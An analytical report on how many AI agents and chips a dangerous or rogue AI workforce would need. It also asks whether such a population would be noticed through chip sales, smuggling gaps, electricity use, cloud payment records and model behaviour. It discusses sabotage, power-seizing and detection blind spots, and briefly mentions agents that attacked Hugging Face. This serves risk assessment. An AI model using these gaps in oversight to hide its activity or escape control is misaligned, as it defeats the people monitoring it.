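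These drawbacks may shrink as models improve and developers find better ways to organise them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They still have trouble when they must treat one another as long-term colleagues with no obvious leader. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, thinks single agents lose track of the task on long jobs because they have to remember both the overall goal and the details of every part, so it gives planning and carrying out the work to separate agents.

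The management researcher Ethan Mollick had expected that people would have to design such organisations themselves, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. Trammell also expects a large one-time gain when machines replace human researchers, since new copies need no training and can share notes and code immediately. But at any given time, adding agents beyond some number still doesn't help, and raising that number is itself a research problem.

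### Faster thinking and slow experiments

A project might take a person ten years, including three spent waiting for physical processes such as deliveries, construction or experiments. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than the person would reduce the other seven years to about seven weeks, so the project would still take about 3.1 years. Any further increase in thinking speed could save at most those seven weeks.

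Suppose also that two of the seven years of thinking have to happen in order, while agents can share the other five.

| Team | Waiting | Thinking in order | Shared thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at human speed | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 agents at human speed | 3 years | 2 years | 2 days | 5.0 years |
| One agent at 50 times human speed | 3 years | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 3.1 years |
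| 1,000 agents at 50 times human speed | 3 years | 2 weeks | under an hour | 3.0 years |

In this example, one fast agent finishes sooner than a thousand slow ones, and adding 999 agents to work alongside the fast one saves only five weeks. If almost all the work could be shared, the thousand slow agents would finish first.

Better judgement could save more time than either. If the fast agent chose its experiments so well that it needed only half of them, the project would take about 1.6 years. Running experiments side by side would also help if none depended on another's result, but it would require extra equipment and staff. Clark quotes DeepMind researchers who expect physical resources and testing to hold back AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas will. In some fields, a good simulator could replace part of the testing. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, where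 engineers could try many changes at once in an accurate simulation but have to test them one at a time on the real production line.

Economists describe such limits with a formula for how well one input can replace another:

*Y* = (*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. *Y* is the speed of progress, *K* the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of AI labour. The constant *α*, which Forethought sets at one half, weights the two inputs, and *ρ* describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with *K* fixed at 1 the speed of progress can't exceed *α*^(1/*ρ*). Economists' estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the gain from unlimited labour to between 2 and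 100 times.

Forethought thinks the lower limits are implausible for AI research. The estimates come from other parts of the economy, where the ratio of labour to equipment typically varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that AI research would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best one instead of its average one. These objections are weaker for a weapons project with one laboratory, because software researchers can shrink their experiments more easily than biologists can speed up biological processes.

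Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price for up to 2.5 times the speed. Ord's four-agent team also cost about double, and it halved the time. At this scale, buying speed is slightly better value than adding agents, and it avoids the problem of dividing the work. But a user who needs more than 2.5 times the speed has to add agents.

### Whether more agents solve harder problems

In an October 2026 essay, Naam argues that large teams of agents are much better at speeding up known tasks than at solving problems one agent couldn't solve alone. Naam compares the experimental gains for teams of up to 100 agents with the gains assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs. On harder problems, the measured gains shrink quickly and may stop. When the curves are extended to a billion agents, they fall orders of magnitude below the forecasts.

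Naam admits there are few relevant experiments and leaves open whether large teams might make conceptual breakthroughs. Extending a curve from 100 agents to a billion is also very speculative. Ord studied the same question and had hoped to find a lower value of *λ*, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but did not.

The best direct comparison gives Naam's view only partial support. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gave identical agents the same task and either let them share notes or kept them apart. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. A game counted as solved if at least one agent in the group finished every level.

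| Agents | Solved with shared notes | Solved separately | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

In one game, LP85, a single agent failed all 64 trials, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Having five attempts instead of one can't explain this difference. For at least one of five independent agents to succeed 65% of the time, each would need about a 19% chance of success, and a single agent would then almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 64 trials.

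Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as the whole team had, and it still did much worse than the team on LP85. But when five agents had to split one agent's usual allowance, they did worse than a single agent with that same allowance, because each had too few moves to learn something worth sharing.

Separate agents did better than teams below about 400,000 output tokens per agent. By the end, a team had used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but using more separate agents to match its results would have taken about four to five times as many tokens as the team used.

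Teams set records on two further problems. In a puzzle about packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, three agents scored 0.945 in three hours, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. One agent proposed a better rule for placing pieces but wrote a slow version of it. A second agent made it fast, and a third improved the rule. In the other problem, four agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution.

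In all these tasks, the agents could see whether a change had improved their results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks with less reliable feedback, two agents that shared notes did no better than two that worked separately. Agents can easily share a discovery when a score proves that it works, but without a score the group may abandon a good idea for a bad one.

Working together sometimes helps agents less when the aim is a single outstanding result. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) quotes a study of simulated societies of agents, which found that interaction helped most in building and maintaining a whole body of technology, and less in finding "one record-setting object". Park and colleagues' teams did find record-setting objects, so the difference may depend on how clearly agents could measure their progress.

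The experiment therefore contradicts a strong version of Naam's claim, since a few agents solved a game that a single agent never solved. It doesn't show that thousands of agents would solve much more. The largest team had five agents, 21 of the 25 games remained unsolved by any team of that size, and Park and colleagues caution that the benefit may diminish beyond five. They also report that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve ARC-AGI-3 easily, so on this test a better model helped far more than a bigger team.

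### What the large efforts of 2026 show

The most famous result from a large team of AI agents is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, a point at which the motion they describe breaks down. The agents took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

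Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of agent time. If Ord's range held for such a large team, one agent could have done the same work in ten months to six years, provided it didn't drift off course. So OpenAI may have used many agents mainly to save time. But the agents could also build on one another's partial results, so a single agent might never have found the proof, as with LP85. OpenAI has published no run with 100 or 1,000 agents that would help decide between these explanations.

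The origin of the method is also disputed. According to a September 2026 Live Science report, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents did start with a promising method, their number is even weaker evidence of how many agents it takes to find one.

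In the same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. A single agent would have needed a little over two years to do the same 20,000 or so hours of work. Agents can search different parts of a database mostly independently, so using many of them almost certainly saved a lot of time, but the discovery may not have required so many. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, who called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude, and Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

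Two efforts to check an existing proof by computer come closest to a comparison between team sizes. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic twice had agents write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
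| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Human direction | one researcher | none during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |

The second team finished about nine times sooner, but this doesn't measure the effect of team size alone, because the second team also used a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the first run. It needed a third as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of three came from writing tokens faster, at about 19,000 per second for the whole team compared with 6,300 for the first. A team at least ten times larger therefore wrote tokens only about three times as fast. Agents may have spent much of their time waiting for one another or for the checking software.

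Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. A platform fixed this by dividing the theorem into smaller statements and listing those ready for work. In November, a lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, who used a shared database to claim tasks and record results. Fermat's Last Theorem suited this approach because mathematicians already knew how to prove it and the computer could check each piece separately. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to formalize a much longer known proof, the classification of finite simple groups. In both cases, the work was more like carrying out a plan than discovering one.

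In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This suggests that a strong enough model can often do original research without a large team, though a single prompt might start a very long chain of reasoning.

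The manuscripts also show that trying many problems can make up for a low success rate. The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems, so OpenAI got hundreds of results by trying thousands. Mathematicians can use whichever results come out, but an attacker who needs one particular discovery would have to hope it was among the 9%. An attacker who could use any of a thousand possible weaknesses would be better off.

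These efforts show that a developer can now put thousands of agents to useful work, at least on problems where a computer can check the results. None of them shows that a discovery needed that many.

### Which catastrophes divide well

Attacks on many separate networks are easy to divide among agents, because no attack has to wait for another. Within a single network, an intruder usually has to finish one step before trying the next, so speed helps more there, especially when defenders are responding.

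The search for software weaknesses is also easy to divide among agents, since they can examine different programs and test what they find. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which agents that coordinated found more weaknesses than agents that worked separately, mainly because they used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens for each weakness they found.

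Breaking widely used cryptography is harder to classify. Agents can try different approaches and check one another's mathematics, as the Navier–Stokes team could. But if the break depends on a single long chain of reasoning, a faster or more capable model would help more than a larger team.

Work on a new pathogen is hard to divide among agents once it reaches a laboratory. Many agents could read papers and compare designs at the same time, but they would have to wait for each round of tests before planning the next. Very fast thinking would not help much either, as in the ten-year example. A model that needed fewer rounds of tests would be more useful than one with more copies.

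The work of running a country is easy to divide among many AIs, because those that replaced officials could handle separate cases and districts at once. Seizing power may instead depend on making a few decisions that fit together and reacting before opponents can organise, which would make faster agents more useful than additional ones.

A secret plan can become riskier as more agents take part, because any of them might reveal it. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, a plan with five agents would stay secret about 95% of the time, and a plan with 300 about 5% of the time. Copies of one model might all keep the secret or all make the same mistake, so the risk could grow more slowly as agents are added. Even so, a saboteur that needs only a few trusted positions has a strong reason not to recruit many more agents.

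## How many chips a dangerous workforce would need

If a plan needs a thousand agents, the number of chips required to run them depends on how much computation it takes to do one person's work. Estimates of that computation differ more than a thousandfold.

Researchers often express these estimates in human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that does the work of one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. A single instance might amount to several human-equivalents or only a fraction of one.

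### From tokens to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalents OpenAI could run. The calculation has four steps:

1. From press reports, Epoch put OpenAI's hardware at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is an amount of AI hardware with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. About 44% of the total, or 480,000, was running models, and the rest was for training and experiments.
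2. Chips that run models achieve perhaps 5% to 30% of their maximum arithmetic speed. At that rate, the 480,000 could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day.
3. GPT-5 probably uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, which gives 20 trillion. The combined median was 19 trillion.
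4. Dividing the daily tokens by the number that replaces one person's working day gives the number of workers.

The last step is the hardest, and Epoch tried two approaches. It first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch also used METR's tests, in which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour.

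| Basis | Tokens per working day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Combined median | about 2.7 million | 7 million |

Epoch's median estimate of 7 million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The 90% range runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, so the median is only a rough guide.

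The number of tokens needed to replace a day's human work also varies by job. If human thinking is converted into tokens, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, while debugging can take it many more. A rate measured on software tasks might be badly wrong for planning laboratory work or running a government department.

### Comparing chips with brains

An older method divides the available computation by an estimate of how much a human brain performs. Cotra estimates that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. That is about one-sixtieth as many workers as the token method gives for the same hardware.

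Part of the difference comes from assuming that each brain works around the clock. If each worker thinks about the project for eight hours a day, the same computation is equivalent to about 350,000 workers, still one-twentieth of 7 million.

The rest of the difference comes from what each method measures. By Epoch's median estimate, a current model uses about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP to do a day's work, a small fraction of what a brain is thought to use. But this holds only for tasks that suit the model, whereas a brain can learn almost any job. The token method is therefore better evidence about work models already do. The brain method may be a more cautious guide to an AI with all of a person's abilities, although estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain too.

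### Counting agents by memory

A year later, Epoch counted agents instead of workers. Its report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, by Jason Li, starts from the supply of the fast memory AI chips use (high-bandwidth memory), which limits how many chips manufacturers can make.

Li projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many chips like Nvidia's GB300 they would allow. Multiplying by the number of agents that each chip could run at once gave the total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the results:

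| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time employees with the same weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 30–170 million | 140–720 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The frontier range includes 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The last column is based on weekly hours, since an agent can run for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40. Li and Bye (2026) stress in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that this compares only hours. Agents can work much faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

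These agents are therefore not human-equivalents as the 2025 estimate defines them. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. It replaces three people working eight-hour days if we count hours, but only about one person if we count tokens at the median rate.

The totals also cover three years of world production, including chips that haven't been made yet, and data centre construction delays could postpone the chips' use. For a small project, the comparison between models is more useful. On the same hardware, a Fable 5 agent uses 30 to 60 times as much capacity as a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent.

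### A million fast copies

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that in this scenario the leading company could by then run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This would use 6% of its computing power, or about a million H100-equivalents, one per copy.

Dean also works with memory instead of FLOP. One example has 1,000 chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, each with the computing power of 100 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters:

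| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, shared by 440 copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| One model across ten chips, shared by 10 copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times faster, but total output is about 15 times lower, so a project that needed that speed would need about 15 times as many chips to produce the same number of tokens.

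Dean's quarter-by-quarter figures are lower than the headline figure, rising from 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 to 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. Dean assumes chips that nobody had built, and rapid AI research that shrinks the best model to 2 trillion parameters while making it far more capable. The copies would be much better than human researchers, so a count of human-equivalents would understate what they could do.

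### A thousand-person research effort

Epoch's 2025 estimate can also show how many chips would replace a research organisation of 1,000 people:

H100-equivalents = 1,000 × 480,000 / number of workers the 480,000 could run

| Estimate | Workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Epoch's range | 300 million | 2 |
| Median | 7 million | 70 |
| Bottom of Epoch's range | 400,000 | 1,200 |
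| Brain-based | 116,000 | about 4,000 |

Dean puts the cost of owning one H100-equivalent in 2025 at about $25,000. Seventy of them would cost $1.75 million, or $1,750 for each person replaced. Even the number of chips in the brain-based estimate would cost about $100 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford but most criminal groups could not. At the median rate, about 320 H100-equivalents could do 4,600 person-years of research, the upper estimate for Los Alamos, in a year.

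The lowest figure isn't realistic for a group with its own hardware, because a large model doesn't fit on two H100s. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs ten just to hold its parameters. If the top of Epoch's range were right, a group with ten H100s could probably run far more agents than it had work for.

More recent figures allow a check. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, while giving each user at least 35 tokens per second. Epoch adjusted its calculation to match 111 real test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5.

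At 2.7 million tokens each per working day, 1,000 workers need 2.7 billion tokens a day. Chips running around the clock would have to generate about 31,000 tokens per second, spread over roughly 900 instances. The number of chips needed depends heavily on how much the model reads before it writes. The last column counts each chip as 2.5 H100s, as Dean does for this generation.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second by each chip | Chips for 1,000 workers | H100-equivalents |
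|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 5 | 13 |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 18 | 45 |
| 128,000 | 150 | 210 | 530 |

Agents read a great deal, so the lower rows are probably closer to real research, though the last row may be too high if the system stores its earlier work. The 2025 median of 70 is within this range, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both use the same number of tokens per worker.

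That number is at least similar to what heavy users of AI consume. Epoch calculates from reports about Meta and Apple that Meta's employees were using about 1 million output tokens a day each, and that some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. But these figures don't measure how much of people's work the AI replaces.

A project that needed a frontier model would need more hardware. If the ratio between Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also applied to Kimi K2.6, the 18 chips in the middle row would become about 560 to 1,130. The increase could be smaller, because a more capable model may finish the same work in fewer tokens.

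### Work the AI can't do

These conversions hold only for tasks the AI can do. Epoch noted in 2025 that people can do many things that current models can't do with any amount of computation. Suppose AIs could do 90% of the work of a 1,000-person project. At the median rate, 63 H100-equivalents would replace 900 people, but the project would still need the other 100, however many chips it had. Their part of the work might decide whether the project succeeded.

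The same problem arises with historical headcounts, which include a lot of factory work. Copies that can do as much debugging as a thousand people can't necessarily do the work of a thousand weapons designers. An average over tasks doesn't show whether the model has the particular skill the project lacks.

Coordination is less of a problem for the comparison, because a thousand agents and a thousand people both duplicate work and get in one another's way. The estimate needs correcting only if agents organise themselves much better or worse than a human team.

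If AI improves, it can do more of a project's work, and each task may take less computation. At the median rate, many organisations could already afford the chips to replace 1,000 people. Those organisations are limited more by what the models can do than by the number of chips.

### How quickly the numbers change

The cost of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

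Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the price of those tokens, so a model that reasoned for longer counted as more expensive. The estimates are imprecise. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% range runs from 2.4- to 11.5-fold, and for a software test the data are too sparse to show that there was any fall.

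*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports an even slower price decline. It covers the posted prices of 3,208 models and finds that, after adjusting for quality, the price of a token roughly halved in a year. Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers a much wider range of models, including many that are poor value. An attacker who could choose freely would probably pick the cheapest model that was good enough, so Roodman's and Gundlach's rates are more relevant here.

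If the computation per task fell as fast as these prices, the 70 H100-equivalents of October 2025 would soon become a handful:

| Yearly fall in computation per task | October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 70 | 23 | 8 |
| 5-fold | 70 | 14 | 3 |
| 13-fold | 70 | 5 | 0.4 |

Once the figure falls below the number of chips needed to hold the model, further efficiency gains allow more workers on the same chips but don't reduce the number of chips needed. A smaller model would lower that minimum. The low end of Epoch's range, 1,200 H100-equivalents, would still be about 130 after two years of threefold annual improvement. The brain-based figure of 4,000 would not change, since it doesn't depend on how any model works.

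### Why a lower price doesn't mean fewer chips

The 13-fold rate probably overstates how fast the need for chips is falling. Competition can lower prices by cutting sellers' profits, and cheaper chips can lower them too, but neither reduces the number of H100-equivalents a project needs.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked only at open models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can offer them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year. For GPQA Diamond, this second step reduced the yearly price fall from 4.6-fold to 3.2-fold, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. The threefold row in the table is therefore the best guide to hardware, although the range is wide.

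Another problem, raised by a commenter on a summary of Roodman's report, is that AI companies have been making large losses. Investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. If so, prices could rise again while the hardware requirement stayed the same.

Counting chips by their FLOP can also understate how many agents they can run. Agents depend on fast memory as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have improved in both. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

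Groups that train their own models may benefit less from better methods than groups that download one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A group training a small model would miss most of that gain, but it could download a model that a large developer trained at full scale.

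### Why the hardest work may stay expensive

The fall in prices applies to abilities that models already have. The cost of running the best available model has been rising by 3- to 18-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, because each improvement has tended to require larger models or longer reasoning. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a further 1% improvement takes 100 times as much computation, so reaching the new level costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did.

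On GPQA Diamond, progress levelled off among models below a fixed cost, so much of the improvement came from spending more. On the mathematics and software tests, however, cheap models improved about as fast as expensive ones.

Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to outweigh the fall in token prices. This is consistent with Roodman's result if buyers spent the savings on better answers. Someone planning a catastrophe might have to do the same if the cheapest model wasn't good enough.

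Difficult work can also be expensive on an open model. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test in 2026, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That is cheap for skilled work, but a project with thousands of such tasks would cost millions of dollars.

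High costs at the frontier may not last. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up, so the early fall may be weak evidence about hardware.

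Suppose a dangerous kind of research at first took 100 times as much computation per worker as Epoch's median. A thousand-person effort would then need 7,000 H100-equivalents. That number would fall to 70 in a little over four years if the computation needed fell threefold a year, or in less than two years if it fell 13-fold a year.

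## Whether a rogue population would stand out in the AI economy

A rogue population is a group of AI instances running outside the control of any authorised developer or user. To do the research work of a thousand people, it might need a few dozen chips or a few thousand. Whether anyone noticed would depend partly on who was looking and on how many other chips were running. The AI industry adds the equivalent of millions of H100s every few months.

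### The world's chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres take time to install new chips. About 16 million were in operation if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the pace may be slowing. It finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and a recent estimate puts growth in the whole stock at 2.6-fold in a year. Growth of 2.6- to 3.3-fold from 16 million would put the number in operation at 42 to 53 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about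 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

Five American developers use a large part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
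| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. The rest probably served smaller developers, people running open models, the systems that choose posts and ads on social media, and work in fields such as video, robotics and biology. Legitimate uses vary so much that an observer has no single normal pattern to compare a suspicious customer with.

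Companies that use AI chips often rent them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. The owner therefore knows how many chips a customer has, while the customer knows what those chips are doing.

### The share a workforce would take

The next table shows how many chips the world would have for each one a dangerous workforce used. It starts from 16 million chips in operation and assumes the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year.

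| Size of workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 16 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 170 |

A workforce of a million would have been larger than SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and about the size of Meta's. It is hard to imagine a new organisation of that size going unnoticed. A workforce of 10,000 would once have been conspicuous too. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 xAI had one with 200,000.

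The project's share of the chip stock shrinks even faster if it also benefits from more efficient models. The median estimate for a thousand-person effort in October 2025 was 70 H100-equivalents, or about one chip in 230,000. If the computation per task falls threefold a year while the chip stock grows 3.3-fold, the share falls about tenfold a year, to one in 2.3 million by the end of 2026.

However, nobody watches the world's chips as a single pool. A bank sees only its own customers' payments, and an electricity company sees only its own grid. A start-up with no products that spends $250 million on chips is just as odd in 2027 as in 2025, even though its share of the world total has fallen. The shares are more useful for judging whether someone could find a rogue population by adding up national or global totals and looking for what is missing.

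### What chip sales can show

The traces a rogue workforce would leave depend heavily on its size. The table below bases electricity and rent on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, when its fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents. For the purchase price, the table uses Dean's figure of $25,000 per H100-equivalent.

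| H100-equivalents | Power | Homes using as much power | Purchase price | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 megawatts | 90 | $2.5 million | $1.6 million |
| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | 8,600 | $250 million | $160 million |
| 1 million | 1.1 gigawatts | 860,000 | $25 billion | $16 billion |

A manufacturer's sales records can show how many chips it delivered and who first bought them, but outsiders have to estimate this from company accounts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. Even for Nvidia, whose figures are the most reliable, the estimate of H100 and H200 sales in the first quarter of 2024 runs from 467,000 to 647,000. With a range of 180,000 chips, a missing batch of 10,000 would be too small to notice.

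Tracking chips after they are sold is harder. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because little information about Chinese systems is public.

Chip smuggling gives the best idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites research by Grunewald and Fist suggesting that smugglers brought more than 100,000 chips into the country in 2024. Epoch thinks the number is unlikely to reach millions. In a separate analysis of trade data for 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At Dean's price, the $3.2 billion difference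 would buy about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records from two countries can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

These estimates support both sides. Despite a major government's efforts, about 100,000 chips seem to have reached buyers who weren't allowed to have them, ten times as many as a 10,000-chip workforce would need. But analysts did notice, and the quantity was far short of a million. They noticed from totals that appeared long after the deliveries, too late to stop a project that needed its chips for only a few months. The comparison also makes getting chips look easier than it would be for a rogue AI, because the smugglers were people with companies, bank accounts and eager customers.

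### Electricity, payments and the work itself

Electricity use shows where large sites are and roughly how big they are. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A million H100-equivalents would need a noticeable part of that, along with new power lines, cooling equipment and probably planning permission. A site drawing 11 megawatts is much less unusual, because factories and ordinary data centres use similar amounts. Electricity use can't show what a site's chips are computing, and it gives only a rough count of them, because a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

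Cloud providers have more detailed records of how many chips an account uses and for how long, who has agreed to pay, and whether the payment arrives. These records help most when someone steals computing time. At OpenAI's average cost, a thief who used 100 H100-equivalents for a month would add about $130,000 to someone's bill, and the account's owner would have a strong reason to complain. Payment records are less useful for judging a customer who pays on time. They identify who rents the chips, but a company studying proteins might order the same hardware as one planning a weapon.

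The AIs' behavior is the most direct evidence. A developer that runs its own model can examine the requests it receives and the model's answers. When someone else runs a downloaded copy, the developer sees nothing, and the cloud provider may see only that the chips are busy. But people affected by the AIs' work can also notice it. Hugging Face could cut off the agents that attacked it without knowing how many chips OpenAI had given them, and a supplier might report a strange order.

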